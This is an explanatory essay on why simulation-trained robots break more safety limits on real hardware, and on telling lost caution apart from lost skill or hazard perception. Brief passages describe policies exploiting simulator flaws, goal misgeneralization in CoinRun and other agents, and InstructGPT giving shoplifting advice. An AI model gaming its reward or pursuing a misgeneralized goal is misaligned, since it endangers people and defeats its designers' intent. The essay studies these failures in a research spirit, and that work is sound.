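# Lost caution or lost skill: interpreting safety failures in robots trained in simulation

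## Background: robots trained in simulation and the safety limits they break

Sim-to-real transfer means training a robot's control software in a computer simulation and then running it on a physical machine. Engineers use it for walking robots, drones, robot arms and vehicles. The physical robot seldom performs exactly as its simulated copy did. It may finish its task less often and break its designers' safety limits more often, by colliding with things, pushing too hard, or passing too close to people. Researchers can easily count these violations, but explaining why the physical machine has more of them is harder, because different faults in the robot can produce the same count.

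### Policies and simulators

A policy is the learned function that turns a robot's observations, such as camera images and joint angles, into actions, such as a target speed for each wheel. It is usually a neural network, and engineers commonly train it by reinforcement learning, which is systematic trial and error. The network produces an action, and a scoring rule returns a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. A training algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

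A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Google DeepMind (2026) describes Gemini Robotics 2 similarly. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the name to Google's RT-2 of 2023. For each new camera image, RT-2 output a short string of numbers giving the gripper's next position, angle and opening.

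A simulator is a program that stands in for the physical world while the policy learns. At every step it computes how the robot and its surroundings move after the robot's action, and what the robot's sensors would then register. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate approximations, the first of the world's dynamics and the second of its observation model. The separation is useful because a simulator may compute motion well and images badly, or the reverse.

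Physical practice is slow and expensive. Lee reports that to collect the demonstrations behind RT-2, Google built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots, which workers steered by remote control through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months. In *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, He and Xu (2026) cite work from 2022 in which thousands of virtual copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty, and the policy then worked on the real robot. Walking and tidying a kitchen are different problems, so these figures don't give a ratio between simulated and physical training time. Still, the difference in scale does much to explain why so much robot learning happens in software.

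The other reason to train in simulation is safety. A virtual robot can fall downstairs or drive into a virtual pedestrian without hurting anyone. A policy that learns by trial and error needs to make some of these errors, because a penalty for hitting people has no effect on training until the policy hits somebody or comes close enough to incur it. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes it as an advantage of simulators that they allow learning from unsafe interactions that would be catastrophic in reality.

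### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap, which Aljalbout and colleagues call the reality gap, is the set of differences in sensing, physics and scenes between the simulator and the physical world. They distinguish it from the performance gap, which is the difference between the rewards the same policy earns in simulation and in the physical world. A wide reality gap does little harm to a policy that tolerates it, but even a narrow one can ruin a policy whose good score depended on an error in the simulator. Policies tend to learn to use such errors during training, because an action that exploits a flaw in the simulated physics earns reward like any other.

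Many of the differences concern motion. Simulators usually model robot parts as perfectly rigid and reduce contact to a few points with a simplified friction law, whereas real materials deform and real friction changes with speed. Most simulators also assume that motors deliver the commanded force instantly, but real motors lag, and the manufacturer's firmware may filter the command. Few simulators model the battery, although its voltage drops when the robot accelerates hard, which reduces the force the joints can exert.

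Simulated sensors also differ from real ones. A real depth camera's error depends on the surface in front of it and the distance to that surface, while many simulators add the same random noise everywhere. Simple renderers leave out lens flare and the distortion that a camera's shutter causes during fast movement. A policy trained only on clean images may fail to recognise an object in a real room.

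Simulated people also contribute to the gap between simulation and reality. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, they are typically simple agents with predefined motion patterns and basic reactions to the robot, which a policy can exploit. For instance, if every simulated pedestrian steps aside, a policy can learn not to slow down. Protective measures can add to the gap too. Engineers often surround a physical robot with virtual walls that were absent in training, and those walls change how the robot behaves.

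### Zero-shot transfer and domain randomization

Zero-shot transfer means running a simulation-trained policy on a physical robot with no further training. He and Xu describe this as an adaptation budget of zero, meaning the robot gets no practice runs, demonstrations or network adjustments in its new surroundings. Engineers may have put substantial resources into the simulator beforehand, but the network that controls the robot has exactly the same weights as it had at the end of training.

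Engineers usually prepare a policy for the real world through domain randomization. Since nobody knows the exact friction of the floor or the exact delay in the motors, they train the policy across many simulators in which such quantities vary, hoping that the real world falls within the range. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomization, which varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomization, which varies masses, joint friction and contact forces. He and Xu trace visual randomization to Tobin and colleagues, who in 2017 trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. A year later, Peng and colleagues varied mass, friction, damping and delay, and obtained a policy that pushed real objects without retraining.

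Companies now use the same method to train whole humanoids. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes simulating thousands of robots in parallel, each with its own physical parameters, and exposing them to slips, trips and shoves. This produced years of simulated experience in a few hours, and the resulting walking policy ran on the real robot without extra tuning.

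Randomization has limits. It varies the parameters of one physics engine, but *World Models* (2026) points out that the engine's structural assumptions may be wrong at every setting. For example, no friction coefficient turns a rigid body into a soft one. He and Xu describe a 2018 case in which varying the dynamics was not enough for a four-legged robot until the researchers improved their model of its motors. Randomization can also make a policy conservative. A robot that must stay upright on every floor between ice and rubber may walk gingerly on all of them, which an onlooker could easily mistake for concern about danger.

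### Keeping safety apart from the task

Many designers who want a robot to avoid harm as well as complete its task subtract a penalty from its reward for each collision. The right size for the penalty is hard to choose. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated test environments, illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the pay is high enough relative to the fine, reckless driving earns more, and training will produce it. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the technical paper behind the same release, Ray, Achiam and Amodei warn that if the penalty is too severe, the policy may fail to learn anything. They add that even a designer who knows how much safety is wanted cannot work out the right penalty before training begins.

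Their preferred alternative is to choose the outcome and let the training algorithm find the fine. The designer states an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. The mathematical form of this idea is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of acting step by step: it consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost, which is a score for breaking safety limits, and a ceiling on that cost. The training problem becomes

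maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J(π) is its expected total reward, C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the cost budget, which the designer sets. (Many versions give later steps somewhat less weight than earlier ones, but the structure is the same.) In a typical robot application, As and colleagues note, collisions with obstacles generate the cost and reaching the goal generates the reward.

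Unlike a penalty inside the reward, the inequality rules out any policy whose cost C exceeds the budget d, however much reward it earns. It gives no credit for lowering C further once C is below d, so a policy just under the budget counts as fully acceptable. Because the reward J and the cost C remain separate numbers, an engineer can also check each one after the transfer to hardware, where a robot may go on delivering as well as ever while its cost climbs.

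Constraints can also reduce the work of tuning rewards. Learned walking controllers often need ten or more reward terms, which engineers may spend months balancing. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) expressed limits as constraints and trained walking controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot with three reward terms, adjusting the weight of only one. Limits are also easier to set than reward weights, which have no natural unit. An engineer can read a joint-angle limit, for example, off the robot's specification.

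The formula limits an average, so a policy can respect the budget and still take an occasional unsafe action, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states explicitly. When training takes place in simulation, that average covers only simulated runs. As and colleagues used ordinary domain randomization to train policies for a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. These policies kept within the cost budget in simulation but exceeded it on the physical machines. The trials were few, five with the car and ten with the Go1 for each policy, but the excess was large.

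### The delivery robot

In a hypothetical example, a wheeled robot carries parcels through a building and must yield to the one person it meets on each run. Its engineers trained the policy in simulation and moved it to the physical robot zero-shot. The robot fails to yield in 5 of 100 runs in simulation and 20 of 100 on hardware.

If each failure to yield costs one unit, the expected cost C is about 0.05 per run in simulation and about 0.20 on hardware. With a budget of d = 0.05, the robot would just stay within the limit in the simulator but incur about four times the allowed cost in the building. With a hundred runs in each setting, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of fifteen failures. The example fixes the number of meetings at one per run, so the difference also can't be explained by the physical robot meeting more people.

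The fifteen extra failures may reflect a loss of skill, a failure of hazard perception, a loss of caution, or a mixture of these. In a loss of skill, the robot might detect the person and choose to stop, but slide on a polished floor into the person's path. Hazard perception would fail if the person stood against a bright window and the robot's camera image, unlike any from the simulator, showed no sign of anybody there. In a loss of caution, the robot would detect the person in time, with working brakes and enough room to stop, but keep going because it no longer gave enough weight to a likely collision relative to a prompt delivery. Only this last case is a loss of caution, which here means willingness to give up speed or progress when harm is predicted.

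The answer matters because each kind of loss needs a different kind of repair. For lost skill, engineers need more accurate simulated dynamics, better control or more practice. They could measure how the real motors and wheels respond and correct the simulator to match (system identification), or run the robot's low-level controller at a higher frequency so that it corrects a slide sooner. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend both for gaps in dynamics and actuation. For lost hazard perception, their survey suggests looking at the sensors, since depth measurements, for example, usually differ less between simulation and reality than colour images do. For lost caution, engineers need to change what training rewards or forbids, such as by setting a smaller budget d or a cost that begins when the robot comes too close to someone, not only when it touches them.

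A fix based on a wrong guess about the cause can create new problems, and it can also appear to work. Suppose the wheels slide and the engineers respond by shrinking the budget. The retrained policy may drive more slowly everywhere and may well fail less often, but the parcels now arrive late and the robot still cannot stop where it should on a polished floor. If the camera is at fault, a smaller budget may achieve even less, because the policy is retrained in the simulator, where the camera detects every person.

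## What counts as caution and what counts as skill

Each of the three explanations for the delivery robot's extra failures names something the robot may have lost. Task skill is the ability to produce the movement or outcome that the policy's actions are aimed at. Hazard perception is the ability to detect danger in the scene and judge how close it is. Caution is the disposition to give up speed or task progress when the robot predicts harm. Any comparison of caution has to hold skill and hazard perception fixed, because a robot with worse brakes or a sharper camera may keep further from people without being more cautious.

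Skill and hazard perception are abilities, whereas caution is a tendency. People who evaluate AI systems make a similar distinction. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do, and it counts risk aversion as a propensity. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability as something a system would usually succeed at if it tried, so a system can have a capability and seldom use it, as when a robot can stop for people but doesn't.

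### Four steps from danger to movement

Suppose a person steps out of a doorway ahead of the delivery robot. To yield, the robot has to detect the person, judge how likely a collision is if it carries on, weigh that against the delay, and carry out the movement it selects. In *Risk, hazard perception and perceived control*, Grayson, Maycock and colleagues (2003) divided human drivers' response to risk into nearly the same steps: hazard detection, threat appraisal, action selection and implementation. They gave drivers about 30 computerised tests, observed some of the drivers on a test drive and ran a large questionnaire survey. The model predicted both subjective and objective measures of how people drove.

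A collision can begin at any of the four steps.

| Step | A failure that ends in a collision | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Register the danger | Glare hides the person from the camera | Hazard perception |
| Judge its likelihood | The robot registers the person but underestimates their walking speed | Hazard perception, or the robot's estimate of its own skill |
| Weigh it against the task | The robot predicts a likely collision and keeps going to save time | Caution |
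| Carry out the movement | The robot brakes and slides into the person | Task skill |

The second step is awkward because the likelihood of a collision depends partly on the scene and partly on how quickly the robot can stop. A failure here is also easy to mistake for a failure at the third step. For instance, a policy trained with simulated pedestrians who step aside may detect a real person correctly and still predict no collision. An onlooker would call the robot callous when it had in fact made a bad prediction.

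A little arithmetic shows where caution enters. Let b be the value of carrying on without a delay, p the probability of a collision as the robot estimates it, and λ the weight that a collision carries in its choice. The robot yields when

λp > b

If b is 1, λ is 20 and p is 0.1, then λp is 2 and the robot yields. If glare lowers the estimate p to 0.04, λp falls to 0.8 and the robot drives on, although λ hasn't changed. A drop in λ from 20 to 8, with p still at 0.1, also gives 0.8. Only the second change is a loss of caution, but the robot does the same thing in both cases, which is why a single decision can't reveal its cause. (The weight λ resembles the fine that constrained training adjusts until a policy meets its cost budget. The fine belongs to the training algorithm, though, and a finished policy carries only the habits it produced.)

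Some robots have parts that roughly match the steps. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes PlaNet, which plans with three learned models. One estimates the current state from observations, another predicts the next state after a given action, and the last predicts the reward in each state. PlaNet generates many possible action sequences, predicts where each would lead and favours those with the highest predicted reward. If a robot worked this way, and its last model also predicted cost, an engineer could look for a failure of perception, prediction or weighing in a specific part of the system. Many robot policies are instead one network that turns images into motor commands. Such a network still has to get all four steps right, but it may not have a separate part for each.

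### Driving skill and driving style

Traffic psychologists have used a similar distinction for decades. Elander, West and French (1993), in *Behavioural correlates of individual differences in road traffic crash risk*, separated driving skill, which concerns the limits of a driver's performance, from driving style, which concerns how the person chooses to drive or habitually drives. Evans (2004), in *Driver behavior*, also distinguishes what a driver can do from what a driver does. Reaction time is an example of the first, and choice of speed is an example of the second.

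Evans insists on the distinction because ordinary driving is self-paced. Drivers set the difficulty of their own task, so they can use extra skill to go faster or overtake in tighter gaps. He reports a study that compared racing drivers who held national competition licences in Florida, New York or Texas with ordinary drivers of the same state, sex and age. Despite their superior car control, the racing drivers had higher rates of traffic violations and crashes in all 12 comparisons. They also drove further, but that accounted for only part of the difference. The study couldn't establish whether racing skill led people to drive more aggressively or whether racing attracted people who already did.

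Skill does improve safety when someone else sets the difficulty of the task. Evans reports a strong correlation between crash rates and performance test scores among bus and streetcar drivers in Helsinki, whose routes and schedules were set for them. The same distinction should apply to robots. Better control should reduce collisions if engineers set a robot's speed and route, but it may only make the robot faster if the policy sets the speed and training rewards fast delivery.

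Hazard perception is also a skill, but a different one from handling the vehicle. The review *Hazard Perception in Driving* describes it as the ability to anticipate dangerous situations on the road ahead, links it with crash risk, and notes that it seems to take decades of driving to acquire. Training studies support treating the two skills separately. *How can we produce safer new drivers?* (Helman, Grayson and Parkes, 2010) found that conventional driver training had little or no direct effect on new drivers' collisions, except for training in hazard perception. It also cites a British study by Wells and colleagues in which new drivers reported more and more speeding and red-light running over their first three years. Collision risk falls over the same period, so these drivers' style seems to have worsened while experience made them safer overall. A falling collision count can therefore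 accompany a decline in something very like caution.

Caution and skill affect each other. Sagberg, Selpi and colleagues (2015), in *A review of research on driving styles and road safety*, object to treating skill and style as independent causes of crashes, and propose that a person's style depends partly on their skill. Young drivers' self-ratings fit that proposal. In *Self-Assessed Driving Skills and Risky Driver Behaviour Among Young Drivers*, those who rated their vehicle handling more highly tended to rate their safety skills lower and to report more violations. Because these are self-ratings, they may reflect confidence as much as ability.

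### Hard cases

A careful but clumsy robot slows down near people, although this makes its task take longer, and then knocks into a shelf because its arm overshoots. By the definitions above, it has caution but lacks skill. Robots can similarly understand a scene well and still act poorly in it. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) sorted the failures of several policies into semantic ones, which involve misreading the scene or task, and execution ones, such as unstable grasps and endlessly repeated movements. The policy π0.5 had the lowest rate of semantic failures but a relatively high rate of execution failures. This only partly supports the case of a careful but clumsy robot, because the comparison concerned failed tasks and did not measure care around people.

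The reckless but deft robot is harder to identify. It passes people at full speed with five centimetres to spare, but steers accurately enough that it seldom touches anyone. If only contact is penalised, it may score better than the clumsy robot. It is still reckless, because it detects the risk and accepts it to save a few seconds. The racing drivers are the nearest human equivalent, though their skill did not keep their crashes down.

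A robot may also break no safety limit because it can't move, as would happen if the delivery robot had a flat battery. In many runs of *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a set of safety tests for VLA models, the robot failed its task without colliding with anything. Some robots halted or swung back and forth until time ran out, and others got stuck in cramped positions. The paper calls the halting "overly conservative" but attributes it to a lack of consistency over long movements, which is a shortage of skill. A robot is cautious only if it gives up progress it could have made, and does so because it predicts harm. A robot that could proceed but stops for every shadow may have too much caution (a very large λ), or its perception may raise false alarms (a p that is too high everywhere).

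Navigation skill alone often produces obstacle avoidance that looks like caution. A wheeled robot trained only on reward will learn to steer round a pillar because hitting it would stop the robot. If a glass vase stands beside the route, where the robot can brush against it without losing time, the robot may well knock it over, because nothing in its training has taught it to leave room for the vase. A person standing in a corridor is both an obstruction and someone who can be hurt, so a robot that steers round people in corridors could be doing so for either reason.

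Finally, a robot may have an accurate estimate of its clumsiness and keep a wider margin to allow for it. Ignoring reaction time, a vehicle moving at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At one metre per second, a robot that decelerates at 2 metres per second squared stops in 25 centimetres, while one that decelerates at 0.5 needs one metre. To stop 25 centimetres short of a person, the first must start braking half a metre away and the second 1.25 metres away. Both robots are equally cautious if they do this. If the second used the first robot's braking figures, it would start braking at half a metre and still be moving when it reached the person, even though it weighed harm the same way as before.

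Good caution depends on skill. A robot must estimate its abilities correctly to set a suitable safety margin, and it can only take precautions it is able to carry out. A robot that can't brake or swerve in time can protect people only by not setting off. Evans suspects that many slow drivers are compensating for known weaknesses in themselves or their vehicles, and that making them speed up would probably cause more crashes. Conversely, training can make people overconfident. Helman and colleagues cite studies in which driver training worsened some measures of safety, and overconfidence is one of the usual explanations.

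### Goal misgeneralization and capability failure

The split between caution and skill closely resembles a distinction in machine learning between two ways a trained system can fail in conditions unlike those of its training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes capability generalization failure, in which the system no longer does anything sensible, from goal misgeneralization, in which it keeps its capabilities but pursues the wrong goal.

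Their best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the trained player generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced this failure.

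To make the distinction formal, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces. The quantity p_agt(τ) is the probability of that sequence if the policy is optimizing some reward function, averaged over the candidates. The quantity p_dev(τ) is its probability if the policy is an unoptimized mechanism, again averaged over candidates. Goal misgeneralization occurs when test reward is low and, on average,

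p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

In other words, the behaviour earns little of the intended reward but looks more like the pursuit of something than like blind mechanism.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the system must also be capable of the intended behaviour in the test setting. This condition matters a great deal for robots. They provisionally count a model as capable of a task if tuning it to perform the task well in that setting would be quick compared with training it from scratch. One of their examples is an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner and collected repeated penalties,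 which is goal misgeneralization. A formal definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also requires the agent to remain robustly capable, so that its failure is not merely one of capability.

The capability condition also applies to caution. Before engineers call a failure to yield a loss of caution, they should have evidence that the robot could have yielded on that floor and in that light. Ngo and colleagues explain why the diagnosis matters for a system that plans. A better model of how the world responds to actions should reduce capability failures. But if the system's estimate of reward is wrong, a better model may make matters worse, because the system plans more competently towards the wrong goal. A delivery robot that gives collisions too little weight might use a better model of its braking to pass closer to people.

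In other respects caution fits the distinction badly. It is a limit on how the robot pursues a goal, and a robot that stops yielding still takes the parcel to the right room. One can restate the intended goal as "deliver without endangering anyone" and the misgeneralized goal as "deliver". Shah and colleagues do something similar with InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. The model still gave detailed advice on shoplifting, and they suggest that it may have learned to be informative whether or not the answer was harmful. They leave the case open because OpenAI told its human raters to put helpfulness first, so training may have rewarded such answers.

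Caution is also a matter of degree, but the definition of goal misgeneralization is all-or-nothing. Shah and colleagues ran into this problem with a simple grid game in which agents collected apples for reward and picked up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, kept up this protective behaviour in 200-step games after the monsters had gone. It gathered more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on the long games, but it did not ignore apples altogether. The researchers place its goal in the middle of a spectrum.

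A better model of degree comes from work on language models. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula in psychological testing, in which the probability of success on an item rises steadily with ability:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b the item's difficulty, a the steepness of the curve, and σ the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For a propensity, they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, so success is likely only when the propensity is neither too low nor too high. They illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a reckless system and an overly timid one both miss the best option. They made their test questions easy so that wrong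 answers would reflect propensity and not lack of ability. Holding skill fixed when comparing two robots' caution serves the same purpose.

The largest mismatch is in hazard perception, which has no separate place in the two-way distinction. Suppose a robot doesn't recognise a person lying on the floor and drives on competently towards its destination. Its behaviour is goal-directed and its score is poor, so it meets Langosco and colleagues' definition. If a few extra training images would fix the problem, it probably meets the stricter definition too. Yet the robot may weigh harm perfectly well. Langosco and colleagues themselves introduce the coin example as an agent that "might not recognize the coin" in a new position. They also treat avoiding obstacles as a capability, so a CoinRun player that dies on the way has had a capability failure. Much of what an observer might take for caution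 in a robot would also count as capability under their scheme.

Skill and judgement can also be hard to separate within a single system. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns agents that propose their own targets and then evaluate them. To reject a bad target, such an agent must estimate whether and how it could reach that target, and the estimate depends on the agent's capabilities. Correcting false beliefs about feasibility therefore reduces failures of both skill and judgement. The robot that is wrong about its braking distance has much the same problem.

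In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, Hadshar (2023) raises the broader objection that the two failures are often hard to tell apart in practice, because a system with a wrong goal is frequently incompetent as well. Her example is a medical system that learns to associate malignant tumours with the rulers that appear in photographs of them. It is bad at detecting cancer in more varied images, which could be described as a wrong goal or a missing ability. She adds that researchers observe a system's behaviour and not its goal.

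The objection is a good one, but experimenters can partly address it when they control the environment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes two checks. The researchers first tested their agents on levels where the intended goal and the suspected substitute required the same behaviour, and the agents did well. On levels where the goals diverged, they scored the agents on the substitute goal, and the trends indicated that the agents were still capable enough to pursue it. Low scores on the intended goal were therefore mainly due to agents pursuing the substitute, not to general incompetence. An equivalent check on a physical robot would need evidence that it can still brake, steer and detect people in the places where it failed to yield, which would take more work than moving a coin in a simulation.

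### Caution as a description of behaviour

Someone might object that all this is unnecessary. On a behavioural view, calling a robot cautious simply summarises behaviour such as slowing near people, leaving room and waiting. The word does not refer to anything further inside the machine. Several of the definitions above give this view some support. Sagberg and colleagues define driving style as a habitual way of driving, whether or not the driver consciously chose it. Shah and colleagues say that a model can have a goal, in their sense, without representing it internally or desiring to pursue it. Hadshar also considers whether it is a mistake to separate behavioural from "actual" goal misgeneralization, since a capable system that acts as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned for practical purposes.

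A robot can be cautious without fear or concern, as the behavioural view holds. But actual behaviour alone is not enough to define caution, because the robot with the flat battery can behave just as a cautious one does. The two differ in what they would do in other circumstances, for instance with a charged battery and a clear corridor. Caution is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody has ever dropped. The behavioural view can include dispositions if it counts possible behaviour as well as actual behaviour, and the definition of caution used here requires nothing more.

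The machine's internal workings still matter because they help predict what it will do in new circumstances. Imagine two policies that slow down equally well for every pedestrian in training. One predicts collisions and avoids actions that lead to them, while the other has learned to slow down near tall upright shapes. The second may fail to slow down for a person kneeling to tie a shoelace, even if the first does. Ngo and colleagues say that a policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Only the first policy meets that description. They say it is an open question how far existing policies without an explicit planner do this.

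Researchers can sometimes measure a human driver's response to danger separately from the driver's actions. Helman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kinnear and colleagues (2009) recorded skin conductance, a physiological sign of arousal, while people watched videos of developing road hazards. New drivers began to respond like experienced ones after about 1,000 miles on the road. Participants did not have to brake or steer, so the measurement is evidence of whether a driver registers a hazard, but not of what the driver would do about it.

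Vo and Phung (2026), in *Beyond Behaviour*, attempted something comparable with three VLA models. They showed the models more than 1,500 videos of household robots causing harm, such as dropping a mug or starting a kitchen fire, always with the instruction "complete the household task". They measured how unusual the change in each network's internal state was from one frame to the next, compared with changes in calm frames. They also calculated whether the robot's first movement would bring its gripper closer to the danger. The internal signal peaked as the harm became visible, most clearly in the parts of the networks that process images and language. It was weaker in the parts that generate actions. The first movements mostly went towards the danger. The exception was X-VLA on one of the two video collections, where it moved towards, away from and sideways to the danger about equally often.

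Vo and Phung warn against reading this as perception without caution. Accidents involve a lot of sudden movement, and when they controlled for motion and changes in appearance, the internal difference shrank to about a third of its original size. A network may thus respond to a falling mug because it is falling rather than because it is dangerous. Vo and Phung also didn't compare the models' first movements with those from calm frames. A gripper at work normally moves towards the objects it handles, and in these videos the harm often involves those same objects, so the models might have reached for the same place had nothing gone wrong.

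## How a robot can become less safe when its policy has not changed

Zero-shot transfer leaves a robot's network unchanged, so the same camera image and joint angles lead to the same action in the simulator and in the building. It therefore seems odd to say that the delivery robot lost anything when it moved to the building.

A policy network's weights determine only how it turns observations into actions. Safety also depends on the world, which produces the observations and determines what the actions lead to. The same policy π can therefore have an expected cost of 0.05 per run in one setting and 0.20 in another. Skill and hazard perception also depend on the setting. A cyclist who can stop on dry tarmac may be unable to stop on ice, without having forgotten anything.

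It is harder to say whether a policy has kept its caution, because training shaped its responses to particular observations. The network still outputs an action when an observation is unlike any of those, but that action may not reflect the same trade-off between harm and delay. The CoinRun player that ran past the coin had the same weights as before the coin moved. Transfer can't erase a cautious response from the network, but it can put the robot in circumstances where the response doesn't occur or is no longer enough.

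### Changed observations

Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, sent Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, to look for objects such as a fridge on one floor of a university building. In two of 66 trials the operator had to stop the robot because it was trying to walk through glass. Spot's planning software computed collision-free paths on a map built from a depth camera, but the camera had not detected the glass walls, so the estimated probability of a collision was close to zero. Giving collisions ten times the weight would hardly have helped.

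The range of the depth sensor also differed, from 5 metres in simulation to the 3 metres the team used on the real robot. For a robot moving at 2 metres per second, that would cut the time between seeing an obstacle and reaching it from 2.5 seconds to 1.5. Motion blur and shutter distortion made the robot miss things as large as wheelie bins, so the team lowered the confidence its object detectors required. The software on Spot was therefore not an exact copy of the simulated version, but these adjustments don't explain why Spot walked into glass. Both incidents began from the same starting point, out of two, so their number is weak evidence of how often Spot would walk into glass elsewhere.

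### Changed physics

Even when the robot observes a danger correctly and outputs the same action as in simulation, the action may have a different result. *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction* (2026) compares a wheeled robot's actual speed with the speed calculated from its wheel rotation on five surfaces. The two speeds nearly matched on carpet and differed most on concrete coated with a mixture of body wash and baby oil. A robot that estimated its speed from its wheel rotation would therefore misjudge it on the coated concrete, so a change in physics can also make an observation wrong.

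*Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) tested a legged robot on a slippery floor using one learned policy, with the same weights throughout, and two different followers, the software that turns a policy's output into joint forces. One follower controlled the joints in the classical way, without constraints, and the other controlled the whole body under constraints. The robot's feet were wrapped in plastic sheeting, and it was commanded to walk at 1 metre per second over oil-coated plastic film laid on foam padding. The whole-body follower performed better.

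A policy's habits can also contain assumptions about physics. Lu and Tian (2026), in *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner*, train a drone to slow down in cluttered spaces by penalising speeds above

v = √(a/κ)

Here κ is the curvature of the flight path and a is the sideways acceleration the designers allow. Dodging obstacles requires tight turns, so the drone flies slowly among them. If a physical drone could produce only half the assumed acceleration, the right speed limit would fall by about 30 per cent, but the trained network would still use the old one.

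The physics can keep changing after deployment. Aljalbout and colleagues list wear and temperature among the effects that simulators usually leave out. A robot could therefore become less safe over the years even if it stays in the same building and its policy's weights don't change.

### Small errors that accumulate

A robot can also drift into situations it never practised. Suppose the delivery robot's wheels slip slightly at every turn, leaving it at an odd angle in the corridor. A person appears at the edge of its camera image, where people seldom appeared in training, and the robot does not yield. The camera works and the floor at that spot is dry. An engineer who examined only the last second of the run would blame hazard perception, although the failure began when the wheels slipped.

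The effect of a small error depends on whether it grows. A position error of 1 millimetre that grows by 10 per cent at each step reaches about 12 centimetres after 50 steps, whereas one that shrinks by 10 per cent at each step soon becomes negligible.

Research on imitation learning, in which a network copies an expert's movements, shows how severe this problem can be. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes a network's error in the states the expert visited from its error when its own actions determine which states it reaches. The second error can be large even when the first is small. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, for smooth and deterministic policies, the second error can exceed the first by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps,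 even in control problems that look harmless. In one demonstration, applying no control eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies, because the system was stable when left alone.

These results don't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, where a robot practises recovering from its own mistakes. But it practises only on mistakes that occur in the simulator. Suppose the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by 1 per cent at each step, and each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before. A bound in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) then allows the real cost to differ from the simulated cost by as much as 99 per cent of the largest possible cost. Most robots will do far better than that, but a small error at each step doesn't guarantee that the total error over a run will be small.

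Practice in a wider range of states should help. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, trained controllers in stages, each with a larger region of starting states. When the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, the first-stage controller failed unless its training had also included random noise. On a harder task, flying a quadrotor drone along a course, both first-stage controllers, trained with and without noise, failed in a detailed simulator.

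### A robot that brakes too late

Suppose the delivery robot travels at 2 metres per second and its policy starts braking when a person is 0.35 metres away. If friction alone limits the braking, the stopping distance is

v²/(2μg)

where v is the speed, μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. In the simulator μ is 0.8, so the robot stops in about 0.25 metres, with nearly 10 centimetres to spare. On the building's polished floor μ is 0.5. The robot now needs about 0.41 metres, and it hits the person at roughly 0.75 metres per second.

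The robot started braking at the same distance in the building as it had in the simulator, where that margin was adequate. In the building the margin was too small, and there are two ways to describe the failure.

On one reading, the robot's caution is miscalibrated. A robot shows caution by the margin it leaves, the right margin depends on the floor, and a robot that leaves 0.35 metres where it needs 0.41 isn't careful enough. This reading seems to suggest a repair, since braking 6 centimetres earlier or approaching at 1.85 metres per second would have prevented the collision. But it also implies that polishing the floor can make a robot less cautious, and that two identical robots can differ in caution because they work in different buildings. "Caution" would then describe how well a robot's habit suits its surroundings.

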